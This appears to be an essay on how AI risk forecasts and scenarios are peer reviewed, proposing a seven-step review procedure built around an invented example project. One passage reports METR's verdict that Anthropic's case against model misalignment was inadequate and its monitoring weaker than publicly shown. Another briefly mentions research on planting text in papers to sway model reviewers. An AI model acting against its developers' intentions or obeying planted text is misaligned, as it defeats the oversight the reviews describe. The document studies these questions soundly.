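The six steps start with whether such AI becomes feasible, then cover whether it is hard to make safe, and end with whether losing control of it amounts to a permanent catastrophe. In December 2021 the foundation published the reviews with Carlsmith's responses and a table of the reviewers' probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002 per cent, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put it above 77 per cent. Kokotajlo was also a reviewer. Because the reviewers filled in the same six steps, readers can see where any two of them disagree, which they cannot learn from the acknowledgements in *AI 2027*.

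Carlsmith's estimate did change. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10 per cent since the draft became public, but he did not credit a reviewer in it. Some reviews had argued for a higher estimate and others for a lower one, and AI had also advanced for a year. The published record therefore does not show that review caused the estimate to double.

In June 2021 the foundation published Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which examines whether AI could push world economic growth to 30 per cent a year or more. It also published responses from reviewers, including the economists Ben Jones and Dietrich Vollrath, so readers can weigh the economists' doubts against the argument. The reviews do not show which passages Davidson changed in response, so they are better evidence of disagreement than of changes to the paper.

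### Government panels and outside auditors

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, assesses research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its review borrows from the IPCC's, though the report is not a scenario. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and other outside experts read them too. Unlike the governments that approve an IPCC summary, the panel cannot block a sentence, because the independent experts who write the report have full control of its content. The report names its reviewers but has no public comment log.

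The editions of the International AI Safety Report are public, so readers can compare the interim report of May 2024 with the full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. The differences between them reflect new developments in the field as well as review. For example, the January 2025 edition opens with a note by Bengio about a new OpenAI model's test results, which came out after the report was written.

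In a different arrangement, the reviewer METR published its own verdict in October 2026. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that, as of July, the danger of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reviewers of the 1995 missile estimate had also accepted its main conclusion while faulting the argument for it.

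METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check that judgement, but they learn of a problem that a public comment period would have missed. METR's published review does not change the risk report's text, so any effect on Anthropic's reasoning would have to appear in a later report.

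| Document | Who reviewed it, and when | What the public can see | Deepest change shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Over 100 readers and the players of about 25 exercises, before April 2025 | 79 names | None traceable to a reviewer |
| *AI 2040* | Company experts, policymakers and players, before July 2026 | The kinds of people consulted | None traceable to a reviewer |
| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | 20 experts, September 2024 to April 2025 | Most names, the method and some changes | Structure: a second ending for the arms race |
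| Carlsmith's report | Invited reviewers, with reviews published in December 2021 | Full reviews, replies and probabilities | Numbers: from about 5 to over 10 per cent, cause unknown |
| Davidson's report | Economists and others, 2021 | Reviewers' responses | None marked |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Government nominees and other experts, before each edition | Names and successive editions | None traceable to a reviewer |
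| Anthropic's risk report | METR, with its review published in October 2026 | METR's verdict, without the confidential examples | None in the report reviewed |

The missing entries in the last column do not mean that review changed nothing. Over 100 readers almost certainly corrected facts and prompted rewrites in *AI 2027*, and its authors may have accepted more criticism than CFG did. The shared documents preserved the comments, so the team could still show what review changed. With the commenters' permission, it could publish a sample or ask someone independent to sort the comments into accepted, rejected and overlooked.

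## How could an AI forecasting group organise its review?

A group that plans its review before inviting reviewers can keep a usable record as it goes, which is much easier than reconstructing one from dozens of shared documents. Each of the seven steps below has a precedent in climate science, intelligence, company planning or AI forecasting, but apparently no group has combined them all.

Suppose that five authors plan a 60-page scenario in which AI takes over most of the research at a leading AI company in 2030. Forty-five pages tell the story, including what happens to jobs and governments, and the last 15 explain the model behind the dates. The authors recruit 12 reviewers and a review editor, and aim to publish on 12 July 2027. The hours are invented, like the rest of the project:

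| Dates in 2027 | Work | Reviewers' and editor's hours | Authors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January to 5 February | Invite people, list the premises, write down rules and first estimates | 0 | 40 |
| 8 to 26 February | Four reviewers examine the premises | 24 | 30 |
| 1 March to 23 April | Authors write the full draft | 0 | Not counted |
| 26 April to 14 May | Eight reviewers read assigned sections | 56 | 5 |
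| 17 May to 11 June | Authors answer comments and revise | 0 | 160 |
| 17 May to 18 June | Editor picks out the main issues, then checks the answers | 30 | 15 |
| 24 May to 25 June | Two reviewers write a counter-scenario | 60 | 10 |
| 14 June to 9 July | Everyone gives new estimates, and reviewers check what will appear | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **194** | **300** |

The review costs each author about 60 hours, or eight working days spread over six months.

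### 1. Review premises before prose

Before writing any of the scenario, the group could send four reviewers a four-page list of its premises, for example that the computing power available for AI will keep doubling every year. It would choose reviewers who disagree with it, and not all in the same direction. Each reviewer would write down a median date for the automation of research before seeing the group's, then send objections and join two calls.

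The main reason to ask reviewers for their own estimates first is that later feedback usually comes too late to change the document, as the IPCC cases showed. Asking first also keeps the authors' number from influencing the reviewers' estimates, and it gives the authors independent forecasts to combine. Combining forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

The group should not expect review to change many minds on either side. Like the opponents in the 2023 project on AI risk, it will mostly learn where it disagrees with its critics, and it needs to know that before it writes 45 pages that assume one answer to a disputed question.

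Review takes each reviewer a modest six hours. The authors' three-week wait before drafting may matter more, because premises that seemed reasonable in February may be out of date by July.

In the example, the authors' median is mid-2030. The reviewers' estimates are mid-2029, mid-2033, mid-2035 and mid-2041, which gives them a median of mid-2034.

### 2. Fix in advance what would force a change

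On 5 February, before any reviewer has replied, the authors send the editor their own estimates and three rules:

- If the authors' median ends up more than 12 months from the date in the story, they move the story.
- If the gap is between 3 and 12 months, they keep the date and print their median beside it on the first page.
- If at least three of the four reviewers reject the same premise, the authors change it or pay for a counter-scenario, a rival story built on a different premise.

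The AI Futures Project had no such rule when Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 and *AI 2027* kept its date. A rule about moves of "more than a year" might not have changed the date. If a team records only whole years, a move from 2027 to 2028 could be anything from a day to almost two years, so the team should record its estimates in months.

The threshold also determines how far the reviewers' median must be from the authors' own to change the scenario. Authors who give advice the average weight of 0.39 will move by more than a year only if the gap is more than about 2.6 years (1 ÷ 0.39). In the example the gap is four years, so the authors move by about 1.6 years (0.39 × 4), to early 2032, and set the story in 2032.

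Moving the story takes a few days in February, before anyone has written it, but might take ten weeks in June. The team therefore also has to state in its rule whether it would postpone publication, even if it already knows it would not.

A group could write these rules in an afternoon. They keep the scenario consistent with what its authors believe, so readers aren't given a date the team has privately abandoned. Authors need not defer to reviewers, who may be wrong, as superforecasters were about the pace of AI. An author who dreads rewriting could still understate how far their forecast has moved, for example by reporting a change of 11 months, so each author sends an estimate separately to the editor.

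### 3. Assign sections so that someone reads the later pages

Eight reviewers now read the full draft between them, with two assigned to each of four 15-page blocks. If they chose their own pages and spread their comments as IPCC reviewers did, about 53 of 150 comments would fall on the first 15 pages and 27 on the last 15, which contain the model. Hardly anyone read the equivalent supplement to *AI 2027* before publication. The group therefore assigns the last block to two people who can read code and gives them ten hours each. The other six reviewers get six hours each.

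The early-career group reviews of IPCC drafts also assigned sections to reviewers, but they had no comparison group without assignments, so the argument for assigning sections rests mainly on how unevenly people read when they choose for themselves.

Some reviewers will drop out. CFG reports that a few of its experts agreed to take part but could not stay engaged throughout. If each reader has a one in five chance of dropping out, independently of the others, a block loses both its readers 4 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the four blocks ends up without a reader is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 per cent. One reserve reader would remove most of that risk.

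Dividing the draft also makes it harder to notice contradictions between distant pages, such as 12 and 50. Every reviewer should therefore read a two-page summary first, and the two model readers should compare every date in the story with the model's output.

### 4. Keep a log of depth, response and reason

The editor numbers each comment on arrival, and the authors answer the deepest ones first. Six entries might look like this after the first replies:

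| No. | Page | Comment | Depth asked | Reply | Depth of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | "Does 'automates research' mean writing the code or choosing the questions?" | Wording | Defined as choosing and running experiments | Wording | Absorbed |
| 48 | 19 | "Your figure for electricity use comes from a chip seller's slides." | Evidence | Replaced with a grid operator's forecast | Evidence | Absorbed |
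| 83 | 33 | "The table has 14 million lost jobs and the text has 40 million." | Numbers | Corrected to 14 million here and on page 41 | Numbers | Absorbed |
| 97 | 38 | "Add a branch in which several countries regulate AI together." | Structure | It would match the existing branch until its last two pages | None | Rejected |
| 121 | 47 | "What if growth in computing power halves after 2029?" | Premise | Added "if growth continues" | Wording | Absorbed |
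| 134 | 52 | "You assume that no company ever releases its best model for free." | Premise | "Noted" | None | Overlooked |

The authors acted on four of the six comments, or 67 per cent. These were all three comments on wording, evidence and numbers, and one of the two on premises. They did not act on the structural comment. The premise comment they acted on, comment 121, asked for a different premise but led to a change of only three words. If a comment counts only when the change goes as deep as the request, the total falls to three of six, with neither premise comment counted.

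Six comments are too few to show a pattern. A complete log of 150 comments on the full draft might come out like this:

| Depth asked | Comments | Absorbed at any depth | Absorbed at the depth asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 70 | 63 (90%) | 63 (90%) |
| Evidence | 35 | 28 (80%) | 26 (74%) |
| Numbers | 20 | 14 (70%) | 11 (55%) |
| Structure | 15 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |
| Premise | 9 | 5 (56%) | 1 (11%) |
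| Whether the document appears at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **150** | **116 (77%)** | **104 (69%)** |

Neither the 77 per cent total nor the 56 per cent in the premise row shows how weak the result on premises is. The authors should keep a separate log of February's objections. Comparing it with the other log would give them a rough idea of whether early comments raise more fundamental objections, though any difference could also arise because the February reviewers were chosen to disagree.

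Answering comments and revising the document takes 160 hours, more than half of the authors' time. Seventy wording comments at ten minutes each take about 12 hours, which leaves just under two hours for each of the other 80 comments. To save time, the authors don't reply to comments about spelling or layout. They also work in one shared table, because Connors and colleagues found that outdated tools for handling comments slowed IPCC authors, review editors and their assistants.

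### 5. Give an editor power to demand an answer

The review editor reads the replies, returns any that do not address the comment, and lists in the published log any comments that never got an adequate answer. The editor cannot rewrite the text or stop publication.

An editor who compared each reply with the revised page would have noticed that the promised changes about the Himalayan glaciers had not been made. The IPCC's review editors have usually started too late to do this, so in the example the editor identifies the most important issues in the first week, as the InterAcademy Council recommended.

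A veto would be stronger, but vetoes have removed some figures from IPCC summaries and ended *Global Trends*. An editor with a veto would also share responsibility for the forecast, which would make it harder to judge the replies impartially.

The work takes about 30 hours, with 15 minutes for each of the 80 comments that go beyond wording and ten hours for following up with people. Single readers judge intelligence papers unreliably, so the editor could ask a second person to check the ten replies about premises or whether to publish, which adds two or three hours. The authors should not employ or otherwise fund the editor.

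In the example, the editor returns comments 121 and 134. The authors had overlooked 134 and now reject it, explaining that a free release in 2031 would reach other companies too late to change the story's main events. They have no good answer to 121.

### 6. Commission a counter-scenario when editing cannot settle a dispute

In February, two of the four premise reviewers rejected the assumption about computing power, one short of the third rule's threshold. By late May only seven weeks remain, too few to rebuild the story, so the team asks one of those two reviewers and the reviewer who wrote comment 121 to write an eight-page counter-scenario in which growth in computing power halves after 2029. The authors may correct facts in it but not change its premise or conclusions.

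CIA red cells work in much the same way, and so did David Abecassis's alternative branch of *AI 2027*. This project prints the counter-scenario in the same document as the main story, because readers may never find a separate one. Both stories also need to include events that would help readers choose between them, which the CIA's Team A and Team B paper failed to do. For example, the counter-scenario could include lower total spending on new AI data centres in 2030 than in 2029.

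A second story can make an improbable future look as likely as the main one. All 12 reviewers therefore estimate the probability that growth in computing power will halve by 2030, and the team prints the range of estimates above both stories.

The two writers spend 60 hours, almost a third of all the outside time. The team should save this step for a dispute that would change how the story ends.

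### 7. Publish the reviews, the replies and the estimates

On 12 July the team publishes the scenario with the signed reviews, the whole comment log and everyone's estimates. Open Philanthropy did most of this for Carlsmith's report in 2021, and the ScenarioMIP team's journal does it routinely. The comments are numbered, so if the log jumped from 133 to 135, anyone could see that one was missing. Robertson had to compare two spreadsheets to argue that comments were missing from an IPCC log.

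In the example, the authors' median would move from mid-2030 to early 2032 in February and to mid-2032 by 18 June. That last date is about five months from the date in the story, so under the second rule the authors' median goes on the first page. The reviewers' median would move from mid-2034 to mid-2033. If everyone also gives probabilities for events in the next two years, the team can later compute Brier scores for the forecasts made before and after the review.

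The authors also publish a list, dated 23 April, of the changes they had planned before reading any comments. The list takes an hour or two to write.

Reviewers may soften their criticism if they know the public will read it. Nobody has tested how much this matters for scenarios. Carlsmith's reviewers published probabilities that differed from each other by a factor of millions, so reviewers can still disagree openly when their reviews are published, at least if they are used to arguing in public.

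### Whom to invite, and on what terms

An open call brings in strangers, but it can draw more comments than a small team can handle. In 2017, the first draft of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming drew 13,000 comments (IPCC, 2026). The first draft of its cities report drew about two and a half times as many. The latest physical science volume had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments, or about 333 per author (IPCC, 2026). At that rate, five scenario authors would get nearly 1,700 comments. Replying to them at ten minutes each would take about 280 hours, almost the team's whole budget.

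Someone other than the authors can filter the comments first, but that takes people and time. According to *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports*, each group review needed between 11 and 50 organisers, and usually took about six months from the call for reviewers to the submission of comments. A small group could let the authors invite eight reviewers and have the editor choose four more through a one-week open call. Applicants would each write one paragraph arguing against one of the scenario's premises.

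Anonymity matters most while the authors are writing their replies, because a well-known name can give a comment extra weight. So the editor removes the reviewers' names before the authors see the comments on the full draft and restores them at publication. In a small field, the authors will guess some of the names. A reviewer who could lose a job by signing should be able to stay anonymous, with the editor confirming the reviewer's type of employer.

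Paying reviewers makes it easier to ask them to spend ten hours on a model. At $100 an hour, the 194 outside hours cost $19,400. The early-career reviewers received a certificate and were named in the IPCC's printed list of reviewers, which may be enough for a student but is unlikely to attract a busy critic. To avoid buying approval, the team should set the fee before the review and pay it whatever the reviewer concludes.

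A flat fee is unfair to reviewers who work in a second language. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which non-native speakers of English needed 91 per cent more time to read a paper and 51 per cent more to write one. At those rates, a review that takes a native speaker four hours of reading and two of writing would take a non-native speaker nearly 11 hours (4 × 1.91 + 2 × 1.51). Paying by the hour, or accepting comments in other languages, would help.

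The draft should probably stay private until the review ends, and the team should then release it with the log. The IPCC handles its drafts the same way. A public draft attracts more critics, as Carlsmith's did, but a dramatic story about AI is newsworthy, and many readers will remember the first date they see even if the team later changes it.

Employees of AI companies are the hardest reviewers to decide on. They know about systems the public has not seen, but they have money and reputations at stake, and confidentiality may stop them from explaining their comments. CFG excluded them, though its experts included a former OpenAI employee. The IEA, by contrast, accepts reviewers from oil companies. A team could include two company employees among its 12 reviewers, ask them to check facts about computing power and current systems, and keep them out of the premise review. It would publish their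 names and employers with their comments, or only the kind of employer if they asked for anonymity.

### Language models as reviewers

AI conferences have run some of the largest trials of language models as reviewers. For the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, the organisers supplied a model's review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system, which could run code and search the web, wrote all its reviews in less than 24 hours. The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But they also judged the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues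 and to contain technical errors.

The survey was optional and measured people's opinions of the reviews, not whether the papers improved. Other results are mixed. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), an overview of this research, describes one study in which 82 per cent of people found a model's feedback more beneficial than some human reviewers' feedback, and another in which models' reviews were generally worse than human ones. Researchers have also tested whether authors can sway a model by planting text in a paper or by admitting minor limitations up front. A scenario team that wants to find its own faults has no reason to plant text, but it could easily sway the model with a modest-sounding section on limitations.

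ICLR, another AI conference, used a model in 2025 to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews, 27 per cent of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews. A scenario team could also use a model to check comments before the authors see them. If a reviewer wrote "this is unrealistic", the model could prompt them for a page number and a reason.

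In a survey of ICLR's 2025 reviewers, 56 per cent did not support official AI-written reviews. Two other conferences that year, NeurIPS and FAccT, prohibited the use of language models for the core work of reviewing.

The IPCC's proposals so far are mostly about using AI for tasks that support the review. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not endorsed, suggests that AI could sort review comments into categories. Grouping similar comments might have prevented the inconsistent replies to the three Iranian reviewers. The rules for the cities report let authors use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they document it, but not for writing text, drawing conclusions or making figures.

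The briefing also lists things that AI cannot do, such as judging a study's quality or recognising that a whole approach is flawed, and attributes these limits to how the systems work. That is hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey, in which people rated AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors. None of these trials tested whether a model's review would point out that a scenario's premise was wrong.

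*The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) describes two roles for the IPCC, which could produce its own AI tools or assess AI analyses that others publish. Either might help with evidence that authors have missed, since the share of indexed climate studies cited in IPCC reports fell from about 60 per cent in the first assessment to around 15 per cent in the sixth.

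Outsiders may act before the IPCC decides how to use AI. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues imagine groups with an agenda using AI to write "shadow versions" of a report during its review, then complaining that the IPCC ignored better input. They ask whether each chapter team should produce its own AI version and justify every difference, which might show what the experts add but could also exhaust and demoralise them. Any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI needs the consensus of its member governments, but a group of five scenario authors can decide its own policy in a morning.

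In the example, the authors run two models from rival companies over the draft on 23 April, before any human reader sees it. The models look for contradictory figures, inconsistent definitions and graphs that do not match the code. This check might have caught the drawing error in *AI 2027* and the two definitions of a "narrow" lead in CFG's report. The authors ask each model for its 20 most serious points, because models tend to overemphasise small ones. They log the models' answers separately from people's comments, because only the latter count as outside review.

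Two problems are specific to AI scenarios. A scenario may feature the companies that make the models, so a model's comments on how those companies behave deserve extra suspicion. Sending a private draft to a company's server may also give that company an early look at it, which the team can avoid by using a model it can run itself.

### How the procedure fails

**All the reviewers may come from one circle.** The simplest sign is that their first estimates cluster around the authors'. Dates from 2029 to 2041 suggest real disagreement, but a range of only 2029 to 2031 would be a warning. Shared affiliations are another sign. Of the 18 people CFG names as consulted experts, ten had current or past ties to just four organisations, including CFG itself. People who disagree about dates can also share an assumption, such as that one American company will lead. The editor should therefore give some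 of the open places to people who work on other subjects, such as labour markets or Chinese politics.

**Readers may take a list of reviewers as an endorsement.** This has happened when launch announcements named famous reviewers without their objections, or when journalists cited the list as evidence that the forecast was sound. *AI 2027* lists Gary Marcus among 79 names, but the list does not show what he thought of it. Printing the pages each person read, and their final estimate, would make the misunderstanding much less likely, because readers could see, for example, that someone who read pages 31 to 45 had not vouched for the model on page 50.

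**The important comments may arrive too late.** The team can check this from the dates in the log. In the example, nine premise comments arrived between 26 April and 14 May, when a rebuild would have taken longer than the eight weeks left. Either the February list left out some premises, or too few people saw it. Next time the team could send the list to all 12 reviewers, which would add 48 hours of review time at six hours each.

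**Hedging may leave readers with little to check.** The editor can test for this by counting the claims that somebody could later mark right or wrong. If the draft contained 40 and the published version contains 24, review has removed two fifths of what readers could check. Counting the word "may" is a poor test, because sometimes "may" is a correction the draft needed. The editor can ask the authors to replace each new hedge with a probability. "AI may displace many clerical workers" would become "there is a 40 per cent chance that the number of clerical jobs in the United States falls by a quarter between 2027 and the end of 2033". Reviewers will probably object to the 40 per cent, and the authors can log those objections too.
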